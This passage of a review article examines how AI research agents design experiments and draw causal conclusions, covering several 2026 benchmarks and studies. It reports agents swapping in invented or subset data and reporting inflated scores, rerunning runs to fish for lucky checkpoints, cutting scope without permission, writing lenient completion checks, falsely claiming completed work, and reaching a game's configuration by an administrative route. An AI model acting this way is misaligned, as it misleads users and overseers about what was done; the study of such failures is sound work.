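The second kind of error concerns which population the effect applies to, which matters for external validity. A regression discontinuity design compares cases just above and just below a threshold, such as candidates who barely won and barely lost an election. In that example, the result applies to close races and may not hold for landslides. GPT-5.3 recognized this design in 95% of cases, but for 28 of the 44 questions it labelled the quantity a "local average treatment effect" instead of the reference label, "conditional average treatment effect". Many economists use the first name for the effect at a threshold, so some of these errors are differences in vocabulary. The missing controls are more serious because leaving out a confounder can change the answer.

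*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests models without giving them any data. A model reads about a policy, its institutional setting and the aim of the research, then proposes a complete study design. The benchmark draws on 744 published social science studies, and the main test uses 74 papers from 2025 to reduce the chance that models have memorized them. The best model without added scaffolding, GPT-5.1, scored 0.578 out of 1 overall and 49% on choosing the type of design.

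The second figure is poor even against a simple baseline. Of the 74 papers, 42 used difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time between a group that a policy affects and one that it does not. A model that always named this design would match 57% of the papers. But researchers can often study a policy in more than one valid way, and the choice depends on data that the model never sees. A mismatch with the published design is therefore weaker evidence of bad reasoning than a missed confounder.

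### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Even a well-designed observational study may have an unmeasured confounder. The E-value, which the statisticians Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, expresses as a risk ratio how strong such a confounder would have to be to explain away a result. A risk ratio of 2 means that exposed people are twice as likely to have the outcome as unexposed people.

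Suppose an unmeasured confounder is $a$ times as common among exposed people as among the rest, and multiplies the risk of the outcome by $b$. If the exposure has no effect at all, this confounder can produce a risk ratio of at most $ab/(a+b-1)$. The E-value is the strength that would be just enough if both associations were equally strong. Setting $a=b=E$ and solving for $E$ gives

$$
\frac{E^2}{2E-1} = RR \quad\Rightarrow\quad E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}
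$$

For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is $2+\sqrt{2}\approx 3.41$. To explain away the association, a confounder would have to be about 3.4 times as common among the exposed and also raise the risk about 3.4 times, beyond what the study already adjusted for. Unequal pairs, such as 3 and 4, can also be enough. For a risk ratio below 1, the analyst takes its reciprocal first.

Judging whether such a confounder exists takes knowledge of the subject, which the formula does not provide. In the 1950s argument over smoking, for example, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues pointed out that if smokers had nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, any factor that fully explained the difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, but nobody had found such a factor.

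The E-value concerns confounding among the people studied, so a high E-value is not evidence that a result will hold in another population. People there might respond differently even if the original result had no confounding. To assess that possibility, an analyst needs to consider how strongly an unmeasured effect modifier changes the effect and how much its distribution differs between the two populations.

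Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, gave four models the main details of four published studies, which together reported 11 E-values. The prompts did not include the formula. GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced all 11 values exactly, and DeepSeek V3 was off by up to 0.23.

The models also judged how likely it was that an unmeasured confounder explained each result. Three were more sceptical of weaker effects, but DeepSeek answered "possibly" every time. GPT-5 mini was in one respect more careful than a published study of pulmonary fibrosis, which drew a single reassuring conclusion about three smoking exposures with effect sizes from 1.26 to 2.13. GPT-5 mini called confounding an unlikely explanation for the largest effect and a possible one for the other two.

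Each model then suggested confounders that the studies had not measured. Xiang and colleagues found the suggestions plausible, and some clearly are, such as exposure to dust at work for smoking and fibrosis. Others may affect the outcome but be unrelated to the exposure. For example, Gemini proposed salt intake as a confounder for industrial pollutants and high blood pressure. Salt can raise blood pressure, but it confounds the comparison only if salt intake also varies with the level of pollutants in people's blood.

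The study prompted the models for every step, from the calculation to the list of confounders, so it does not show that an agent would run a sensitivity analysis on its own.

### Agents that choose their own experiments

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) tests agents on failing production systems. Each system is a simulated "world" with a hidden causal model, set in one of ten places, such as a greenhouse, a data centre or a hospital ward. The system's output has fallen, and the agent may run up to 15 experiments to find out why before it proposes a repair. In each experiment, the agent can either measure 400 units as they are or set any combination of about 25 controls on a new batch of 400.

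In one greenhouse, the system waters the plants about 12 times a day when the best rate is about 26, and this starts a hidden process that damages the leaves. Soil moisture and canopy temperature correlate with yield, but only because both depend on when the crop was planted. Other controls relieve the leaf damage without removing its cause. Chen and colleagues assigned the causal roles at random, so an agent can't rely on what it knows about greenhouses.

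An agent succeeds in a world if its fix recovers at least 90% of the improvement from the best available fix and its account of the causes scores at least 80%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models succeeded in less than 4%. Single runs are noisy, and GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate ranged from 22% to 43% over three runs on the same 54 worlds.

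The worlds have nine causal structures, and a different kind of careless analysis fails on each. The table shows how often the fix alone passed.

| Structure | What makes it hard | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A confounded signal looks like a cause | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| Selection | A filter distorts the existing records | 58% | 56% | 50% |
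| Confounded reversal | The correlation points the wrong way | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Instrument only | Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| Surrogate trap | A control improves the reported outcome but not the real one | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Dose window | Both low and high doses fail | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| Competing causes | Two separate causes each need a fix | 2% | 6% | 0% |
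| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly in combination | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one group and harms another, and a second cause needs its own fix | 0% | 6% | 0% |

One simple procedure ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions and then adjusts the dose. It found a working fix in 53% of all 540 test worlds, compared with 37% for Claude Opus 5.5. The procedure had the advantages of keeping all its data in memory and not having to explain the causes well. Still, an agent can evidently repair many of these systems without much causal insight, as long as it tests its guesses.

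Agents do much better when someone else has formulated the question. In a second part of the benchmark, they have four turns to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether one variable affects another. They can still request data and run experiments. Nine of 17 models scored 96% or more in at least one scaffold that Chen and colleagues tried. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 100% in one of them, although it almost never repaired a system.

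The GPT-6 models showed the opposite pattern. GPT-6 Astra, which was the best at repairs, scored between 62% and 94% on the posed questions, depending on the scaffold. An agent's skill at answering causal questions is therefore a poor guide to how well it will investigate when nobody has given it a question.

### When a treatment helps one group and harms another

The hidden-subtype worlds resemble a common failure of external validity, because the average effect could reverse in a population with a different mix of the two subtypes. The correct fix is to give the treatment only to units with a certain value of a measured marker.

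Success rates were close to zero. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired none of the 60 worlds of this kind, GPT-6.1 Sol failed in all 18 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in one of 18 (6%).

Agents can fail in these worlds even if they notice the subgroups, because the worlds also contain a second cause that requires its own fix. In three of its 60 attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote exactly the right policy for the two groups but failed because it didn't address the second cause. The need for two fixes is enough by itself to make the leading models usually fail. The top three repaired at most 6% of the competing-cause worlds, which have two causes but no subgroup policy to find.

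Claude Opus 5.5 did not write the exact policy in the other 57 attempts, so it probably had trouble with the subgroups as well, though it is hard to tell how much. An agent may stop looking once it has found one cause and seen output rise, or it may spend its experiments on the second cause and never compare the groups.

Twelve of the posed questions provide a partial comparison. They ask for an action that improves the outcome in each of two subgroups, and the 17 models averaged about 80% on them. Several models scored 11 out of 12 (92%), the highest possible score because one question had no correct answer. In these tasks, agents could compare effects across subgroups when the question told them that both subgroups mattered.

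### Whether models know more than they apply

One interpretation of these results is that models have the causal knowledge they need but do not use it unless asked. The lower scores without hints in CausalPitfalls and Gemini 3.1 Pro's near-perfect score on explicitly posed questions are consistent with this. So is the drift-detection project described earlier, in which a subagent asked to act as referee raised an objection that the manuscript did not address.

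The repair worlds are weaker support than they first appear, because the agents had a strong hint that confounding and subgroups might matter. The instructions explain how the grading works, and the answer form has places for the confounded signals and for a policy that depends on a marker. The repair tasks also differ from the posed questions in much more than the request, including the number of controls and the need to find a dose.

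The record of experiments suggests other causes of failure. In their first runs, the GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the helpful direction in nearly 90% of worlds, but only about half their attempts included a working fix. The rest usually lacked the right dose or a second control. Once any agent had run a working fix, it recommended that fix 95% of the time. These agents mostly knew how to use good evidence but ran out of experiments before they had it.

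Limited memory caused some of the failures. At each turn, an agent normally sees only its latest result and its own notes. When Chen and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the whole history, it passed both checks in 56% of worlds, up from 41% in its first run. The history contains no causal advice, so the improvement must come from the agent keeping better track of what it had already found. GPT-6.1 Sol did not improve when shown the history, so memory does not explain every failure.

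*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tests 30 models on a problem where the visible data are misleading. An agent designs drones and sees damage reports only from those that return. In one family of scenarios, a working antenna reveals the drone to the enemy, so most of the survivors have damaged antennas. Strengthening the antenna, the obvious response, lowers survival. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 68% survival, while the best possible designs reach 78–85%. Balancing the sample to remove the selection bias raised the average across models from 63.8% to 72.5%.

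Only 5–7% of the agents' reports earned credit for identifying the mechanism. Among agents whose designs did well in small trials, those that earned this credit did 3 points better in the final test of 1,000 drones, and the others did 4.5 points worse. This is a small-scale case of external validity, but it rests on few sessions, and the model judges agreed only moderately about which reports deserved credit.

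More reasoning did not help GPT-5.5 in the drone game. It averaged 66.8% at its default setting, 67.8% with more reasoning and 65.4% with the most. If the problem were unused knowledge, more reasoning might have helped. But this result does not rule out unused knowledge, because extra reasoning may not help an agent that never considers which drones are missing from its data.

An accident in the same project comes closer to testing this. In early runs, the software exposed the scenarios' internal names, one of which included the words "trap" and "env_shift". An agent inferred from this name that conditions would change between its trials and the final test. Survival in the affected runs was 18.5 points higher on average than after Chen and colleagues hid the names. The exposed names may not explain the whole difference, because at least one model also found the game's configuration through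 an administrative route. GLM-5.1's 94% survival exceeds what the best designs should achieve, so better causal reasoning cannot account for all of the gain.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) counts an ordinary answer as cautious if it states that the evidence cannot establish causation, identifies what stands in the way, and proposes further tests. This definition covers only what a model writes, not its internal knowledge. That restriction is sensible because a model may answer a hinted question correctly only because the hint supplied the missing idea.

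Current evidence suggests that models' failure to use what they know explains part of the gap on single questions and less of the failure in long investigations, where agents also lose track of results and miss combinations of causes. For changed populations, nobody has yet separated this from other reasons for failure. A direct test would run the same agent twice in a world with hidden subtypes and only one cause, mentioning the subgroups in only one of the runs.

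## What agents choose to test, and on how much data

In the repair worlds, agents chose their experiments, but the benchmark supplied the system they studied. An agent with an open research question also chooses the datasets, models, random seeds and methods to compare against, usually before it has any results. A random seed is the number that determines the random parts of a training run, such as the model's starting weights.

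Each choice limits what the agent can claim. With only one seed, it cannot tell a real gain from a lucky run. The comparison method matters just as much, because "sorting improves accuracy" means "sorting is more accurate than random order". Practitioners who already arrange their examples from easy to hard cannot tell from a gain over random order whether they should switch.

### Too few cases, or the wrong kind

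An experiment with too few cases gives an imprecise result. Adding more cases of the same kind makes the result more precise but provides no basis for claims about other kinds of cases.

Suppose an agent measures the gain from sorting on $D$ datasets drawn at random from the target population, and repeats the comparison $R$ times on each. The true gain varies between datasets with standard deviation $\tau$, and chance adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each comparison. The variance of the average gain is then

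$$
\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\tau^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma^2}{DR}
$$

With invented values of $\tau = 2$ points and $\sigma = 1$ point, the standard error (the square root of this variance) is as follows.

| Datasets | Comparisons on each | Total comparisons | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2.00 points |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.71 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.64 points |

Ten comparisons spread over ten datasets give a far better estimate for datasets in general than a hundred on one. An agent with a single dataset also cannot estimate $\tau$. Its hundred comparisons would give a standard error of 0.1 points, which is correct for that dataset but twenty times too small for datasets in general.

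The formula depends on the random draw. If all ten datasets contain film reviews, the small standard error applies only to film reviews.

### How two systems pick benchmarks

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2 choose datasets. Luo and colleagues invented a task for the test, because a system might pick a real benchmark dataset for its fame or because the underlying model has memorized it. Each example is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule accepts the string only if it meets every condition, such as "exactly three triangles" and "the fourth symbol is red".

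One study used 20 datasets of increasing difficulty. Each step in difficulty made the rule more complex, the strings longer or the set of symbols larger. All 20 had the same number of examples and the same scoring. For each dataset, the agents saw only a random five-letter name and an invented "previous best" score, which was lower for harder datasets. The prompt listed the datasets in a different order on every run and asked the agents to choose four.

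Agent Laboratory chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. That share was 79.6% when the prompt left out the previous best scores. The agent showed no preference for easy or hard datasets.

Taking the first four datasets on the list did no harm in this experiment because the list was shuffled, which made them the random sample that the formula above requires. But the lists agents use in practice are not shuffled. A user may put the most convenient dataset first, and a repository may sort by downloads, so the agent's sample would favor convenient or popular datasets.

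The AI Scientist-v2 behaved differently. Luo and colleagues had it generate 1,000 research ideas without running them, and 350 named specific benchmarks. When it generated another 1,000 without being shown the previous best scores, 308 did so. The table shows how the chosen benchmarks were distributed across five levels of difficulty.

| Difficulty | Previous best scores shown | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
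| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

The system's choices were spread about evenly across difficulty levels when the scores were hidden, as they would be if it knew nothing about difficulty, but almost half were easy datasets when the scores were shown. The system had no results of its own yet, so it can't have been picking datasets where its method had done well. It may have taken a high previous score as a sign of an established benchmark, but the resulting bias is the same whatever the reason.

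If a method adds 5 points on easy datasets and 1 point on all others, its average gain over an even spread of difficulty, with 20% easy datasets, is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 points. If 47.1% of the datasets are easy, the average gain is 2.9 points. An analyst who knew the difficulty of each dataset could reweight the results, as with the young and old patients, but a reader of the finished paper sees only the datasets' names.

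### Replaced data, metrics and results

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the systems cheat with test data. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so no method could be expected to score much above 80% or 70%, respectively, without cheating. Neither system appeared to train on the test set in 20 runs each. Some runs still exceeded the expected ceiling because the systems had replaced the data.

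Agent Laboratory evaluated one method on a subset of the benchmark and another on a dataset it had made up, noting in its log that this would speed up prototyping. The AI Scientist-v2 used subsets or invented data in five runs, and reported 100% accuracy in three of them and 97% in a fourth. A reader would assume those scores were for the benchmark the user supplied, but they are for an easier dataset that nobody else has. This is worse for external validity than choosing a narrow benchmark, because the reader is wrong about which data the agent used.

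The choice of outcome measure was often arbitrary too. Luo and colleagues offered the agents two equally good versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to strings with many different shapes and the other to strings with many different colours. Agent Laboratory used only the shape version in all 20 runs where the prompt listed it first, but used both versions in 17 of the 20 runs where the colour version came first. The AI Scientist-v2 used neither in 16 of its 40 runs and reported another measure, such as training loss. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system picked the more flattering measure, but a result on a measure the user didn't request may still fail to answer the user's question.

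The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory both favoured experiments with high test scores. Each system uses a language model to decide which of several experiments to build on or report. Luo and colleagues gave the model five experiments ranked the same way on training, validation and test data, then reversed only the test scores. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist-v2 picked the experiment with the best training and validation scores 82% of the time. Afterwards it did so 31.5% of the time, and in 49% of trials it picked the experiment with the worst training and validation scores, which now had the best test score. Agent Laboratory's rate of picking the experiment with the best training and validation scores fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. An experiment selected partly for its test score owes some of that score to luck, so it will tend to score lower on new examples, even from the same source.

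Agents can exploit luck in the same way by rerunning experiments. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way of training language models. Both struggled, and both repeated near-identical training runs until they got better scores by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. If a useless method's scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true mean, whereas the spread of all ten scores could be used to estimate the noise.

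Luo and colleagues tested systems built on language models from 2025 or earlier, so their percentages are not estimates of the rates for current agents. Owen and Bye's October 2026 result involves the same temptation.

### Small experiments in 117 papers

Controlled tests show how a system chooses from a list. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined what general coding agents do when they choose everything except the topic. Three agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, from operating systems to computer vision, at a cost of about $9 per paper. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers reached the acceptance bar of a leading conference, mainly because their experiments were weak.

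A paper counted as "underpowered" if its experiments were too limited for its question, for example if they used one small dataset where the field expects several, one model size where it expects a range, or one seed for a comparison whose result depends on chance.

| Agent | Underpowered papers | Experiments planned per paper | Papers that departed from the plan | Hours per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
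| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 10 of 39 (26%) | 10.6 | 18% | 13.0 |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 16 of 39 (41%) | 5.7 | 21% | 6.8 |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 32 of 39 (82%) | 13.2 | 33% | 4.1 |

The agents ran small experiments for different reasons. Codex planned little and carried out most of its plan. Kimi Code planned the most but spent the least time, so a large part of its plan produced no results. All three agents also tended to compare their methods with older ones, even when their own related-work sections discussed newer ones. This problem can occur even in papers that use many datasets.

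The "underpowered" label covers both of the limits that the formula separates. Using a single seed makes a result imprecise, while using a single dataset leaves a wider claim unsupported, and the published rates count both problems together. The label also includes papers openly presented as pilot studies.

Some agents may have used a single seed because of the study's written guidelines, which included instructions to "use a fixed random seed for reproducibility" and to cut seeds, datasets or model sizes from a plan that would not fit the time budget. The guidelines also required several datasets for a claim of generalization. Since all three agents worked from the same guidelines, the instructions cannot explain why Kimi Code's rate was three times Claude Code's.

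A polished manuscript can hide small experiments. An automated reviewer that saw only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 it gave human submissions to a leading conference. Model reviewers that could also open the code and results scored the same papers 0.85 points lower.

More recent models still test too little. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees, and on research tasks the models relied on their first attempts. A first attempt covers only one set of conditions, any of which may be unusual.

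An earlier round of the same project shows how that can produce a false finding. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other language models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of runs ended without an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about what the models can do. Every run used the same limit, so the results could not show its effect, but rerunning the experiment with a higher limit would have exposed the error.

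### Required experiments that agents never ran

In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), scientists set the scope of the research, whereas the agents in Zhang and colleagues' study set their own. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and wrote down what a successful one must include. Nine agents attempted all 15, knowing all the requirements. The agents had no time limit, and the scientists helped decide how much computing power each problem needed. Six problems came with eight H200s, which are among the more powerful graphics processors for this work.

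None of the 135 submissions met all the requirements. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 randomly chosen submissions and found that in 21 (33%) the agent had reduced the scope without permission, by running fewer experiments, making an easier comparison or pursuing a narrower objective than the scientist had asked for.

Researchers often narrow a project for good reasons, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, but here the agent changed a range of conditions that the scientist had specified. If the task calls for testing a method on several materials and the agent tests only one, the experiment won't answer the scientist's question about the others, even if it goes well.

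Some gaps arise from a faulty check rather than a decision to cut the work. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings of a parameter, but its launch script included only one of the settings. It then built its completion checker from the script's list instead of the original plan, so the checker reported that all 41 runs were complete even though four planned experiments had never started. Lee and colleagues found this kind of lenient checking in 58 of the 64 logs.

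In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol did test whether its result carried over. It developed a model of how atoms interact, and the model did worse than the existing method on all three materials set aside to test transfer. The agent then stopped trying to improve the method and wrote a paper centered on the shortfalls. Lee and colleagues count this as giving up too early, which is fair because the task was to build a method that works. But as a report of external validity, the paper is much better than one that left out the three materials.

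### Language models standing in for people

A research agent that studies human behaviour can avoid the cost of recruiting people by asking a language model to play them. Benjamin Manning, Kehang Zhu and John Horton automated such studies in *Automated Social Science* (2024). Their system proposes a hypothesis as a causal diagram, then creates simulated people who differ in the supposed causes. In a negotiation over a mug, for instance, it can vary the seller's attachment to it. The simulated people talk to each other, and the system estimates the effect of each cause from the outcomes. The paper also simulates a bail hearing, a job interview and an auction.

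Internal validity can be high because the system assigns the causes itself, but no humans took part. If the target population is human, this is an extreme failure of overlap, because a model told to act as a 70-year-old seller is not one of the 70-year-old sellers in the target population. The model's behaviour also comes from a different mechanism than human behaviour, so adjusting the simulated ages and incomes to match a census would not help.

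Manning and colleagues found that prices in the simulated auctions closely matched auction theory. This match is encouraging, but the theory was probably in the model's training data, and real bidders do not always follow it.

Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou (2025) reran 156 published psychology and management experiments with language models in place of the human participants. About three quarters of the main effects reappeared in the same direction, but only around half of the interactions (cases where one factor changes the effect of another) did. The simulated effects were typically larger than the human ones, and the models usually produced an effect where the original study had found none.

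Simulated subjects' weakness with interactions matters most for external validity, because it makes them a poor guide to effect modifiers. Simulations also produce false positives, so an agent that uses them to screen hypotheses will accept many that would fail with people. Published experiments may be in the models' training data, in which case the agreement on main effects overstates how well simulation would predict a new experiment.

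Experiments on simulated subjects can give precise but narrow results. An agent can run 10,000 simulated negotiations overnight and report a tiny standard error, but the result describes only how one language model behaves under one style of prompt. That sample would be appropriate for a study of language models, but for a claim about people, it can only help researchers decide which experiment to run on them.

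### Limited computing power and open disclosure

A defender of these systems could say that narrow tests simply reflect small budgets and do no harm if the paper is open about them. Human researchers publish pilot studies too. A paper that reports results for one model and one dataset is not misleading if it limits its conclusion to them.

Budget limits do not fully explain these choices. Zhang and colleagues had Codex repeat its eight GPU topics on faster hardware, and its average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. They tested only one agent this way and did not report whether the share of underpowered papers changed, so the result is suggestive at most. The scope cuts that Lee and colleagues found are stronger evidence, because those agents had ample hardware and no time limit. The AI Scientist-v2 would have saved little or none of its budget by favouring easy benchmarks, because all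 20 datasets were the same size. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol spent part of a large budget repeating themselves.

An agent with a small budget can still test on a range of datasets. Training once on each of ten small datasets takes about as much compute as training ten times on one of them, and under the formula's assumptions it provides much more evidence about datasets in general. But an agent with one graphics processor cannot train a very large model, so the honest course is to limit its claim to the model sizes it tested.

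Whether the papers disclosed their limits depended heavily on the agent. Codex often presented its papers as pilot or feasibility studies. Zhang and colleagues found that only 5% of its papers contradicted its own code or results, so readers could mostly trust that description. The figure was 31% for Claude Code and 77% for Kimi Code. The guidelines included a request for such disclosure and a model sentence saying that generalization to other domains is untested, so Codex's openness was partly a response to that request.

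Elsewhere, disclosure was often missing. Neither of the two Agent Laboratory papers that used a subset or invented data said so, and The AI Scientist-v2's papers sometimes did not either. Fable 5's write-up mentioned its reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, while GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention its own. Lee and colleagues found false claims of completed work in 68 of 135 submissions. Such claims were much less common from the newest models, appearing in one of 15 submissions for GPT-6 Astra and two of 15 for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with nine or more for six of the other agents.

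So the defence holds for an honest pilot study with a narrow conclusion, and Codex wrote several of those, but it does not hold when the paper describes experiments that never took place. Naming a dataset also does not disclose how the agent chose it. Even if The AI Scientist-v2 had truthfully listed four easy benchmarks, a reader would need to know that it had 20 to choose from and could see the previous best score on each. That information is in the log but not in the paper.

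## Whether an agent's conclusion follows the data it analysed

An agent can run suitable experiments and disclose them honestly but still write a conclusion that does not depend on the results. Suppose the agent in the sorting example already believes, from its training data, that orderly examples help models learn. It trains its ten models and writes "Sorting improves accuracy", but it would have written the same sentence if the sorted runs had scored three points lower. The agent is restating its prior belief, not generalising too far from a finding about film reviews.

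This problem therefore has to be resolved before any question about other populations. The transport formula reweights the effects that a study measured, so it cannot help if the agent took the reported effect from memory.

### Removing or reversing the evidence

A correct answer does not show how the agent reached it. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, addressed this by changing the data while keeping the question the same. They used 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published single-cell studies, which measure how active each gene is in individual cells. For each question, they chose in advance a statistic that identifies which answer the data support. They then ran the same agents on the original data, a version without the decisive evidence, and a version in which the evidence favoured a different answer.

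One question is which gene was used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells. In the original data, it is highest for PECAM1. To withdraw the evidence, Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the file. To reverse it, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, which made PAX7 the supported answer.

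Their measure, evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA), credits a correct answer only if the agent also responds properly to both changes:

$$
\text{EGA} = \Pr\big[\,a = c \;\text{ and }\; (a_w \neq a \text{ or the agent flags the gap}) \;\text{ and }\; a_r = c'\,\big]
$$

Here $a$, $a_w$ and $a_r$ are the agent's answers on the original, withdrawn and reversed data, $c$ is the correct answer (PECAM1), and $c'$ is the answer that the reversed data support (PAX7).

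All 16 runs on this question answered PECAM1 on the original data. Eleven gave the same answer both when PECAM1 was deleted and when the values were swapped. Two kept PECAM1 when it was deleted but switched to PAX7 when the values were swapped. With PECAM1 deleted, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that the gene was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left". Only the three Claude Haiku 4.5 runs both flagged the missing evidence and switched to PAX7 after the swap. Accuracy on this question is 16/16, while EGA is 3/16.

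The table gives the results over all 18 questions.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

On average, the three Claude models were 95% accurate with the data and 83% accurate without it, but their EGA was 41%. Chance variation does not explain the gap. When Zhang and Li only shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the identifiers, the Claude agents gave the same answer 98% of the time, as often as when they repeated a run.

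The 41% probably understates how much the agents used the data. An agent that cannot find PECAM1 can still check the other three genes, see that none fits, and choose PECAM1 by elimination. This is a reasonable use of the remaining evidence, but the agent fails the withdrawal condition unless it flags the missing gene. The question is also about which gene "was used" in the published study, and deleting a gene from the file does not change that. Reversing the data is a cleaner test, and the Claude agents followed the reversed data in 61% of runs.

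The answer format also affects what agents conclude. When Zhang and Li let the Claude agents answer that the data were insufficient, the agents did so in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence and in none with the original data. So in many runs the agents could recognize that evidence was missing, but the original format gave them no way to report it. The extra option helped less with reversed data, where the agents still gave the original answer in about a fifth of runs.

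### When an agent overrules the data

A scientist whose result contradicts well-established biology might reasonably suspect the data. In one dataset that Zhang and Li had deliberately reversed, Sonnet 5 found that RHO, a gene known for its activity in the eye's rod cells, was most active in cone cells. It correctly suspected the data, concluding that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated", and answered rods "from known biology".

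This defence covers only some of the cases. Most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed only 67% of reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types. Established biology doesn't rule out such a change, and a study of new patients might find one.

To test whether prior knowledge was responsible, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, but their accuracy with data hardly changed, going from 94% to 91%. They followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and their EGA rose from 39% to 69%. The agents could evidently do the analysis, but their knowledge of the genes had made them less likely to follow the data. Removing the names also removes other cues, so prior knowledge may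 not explain the whole difference.

Results on four synthetic genetics problems, where models have little to remember, fit the same explanation. When Zhang and Li reversed the data, the Claude agents' answers changed as they should in 53% of runs. Repeated runs on unchanged data agreed at about the same rate (47%). The agents did poorly on these problems because their calculations were imprecise, not because they ignored the data.

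Eighteen questions is a small sample, and all of them are about published findings. The results show that a high score on such questions is poor evidence that an agent would notice an unexpected result, but they don't show how often agents fall back on memory when researching new questions.

### When the verdict moves and the estimates do not

In many studies, an agent must turn dozens of estimates into a single conclusion. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) examined this step in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. They had agents study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied using the same survey data. Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each carried out the analysis 20 times, from research plan to written conclusion.

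With a neutral prompt, the agents' verdicts resembled those of human teams. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 2 of 20 runs and Codex in 3 of 20, compared with 8 of 72 teams. Most estimates from both agents, and from a sample of 20 human teams, were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code declared support for the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 10% of runs before. The share of its estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Codex changed little on either measure, declaring support in 5 of 20 runs.

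A neutral run of Claude Code already contained about 53 estimates, roughly ten of which significantly favoured the hypothesis. The agent could therefore comply with the prompt by giving those more weight, without producing new estimates. It was following an instruction rather than showing a bias of its own, but someone who reads the conclusion without the prompt would take it for a summary of all the results.

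Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to plans that lacked a decision rule. A typical rule was to declare support only if at least four of six coefficients were negative and significant. Eleven of Claude Code's 20 neutral plans had a decision rule, compared with 8 of the 20 plans written under the instruction to seek support. Of the 12 support-seeking plans without one, at least 10 led to a verdict of support.

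This can only be part of the explanation. Since 18 runs declared support, at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have done so, whereas none of the 11 neutral runs with a rule did. Three runs openly loosened their criteria, for example by counting how many estimates were in the right direction, whether or not they were significant. A written rule may help, but an agent can choose a lenient one or ignore it.

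In another condition, the prompt told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. This had much less effect, and the average estimates barely moved. Claude Code's verdicts of support rose from 2 to 5 and Codex's from 3 to 4, changes small enough to be chance. With only 20 runs per condition, a moderate effect could have gone undetected, but neither agent showed anything like the jump to 90%.

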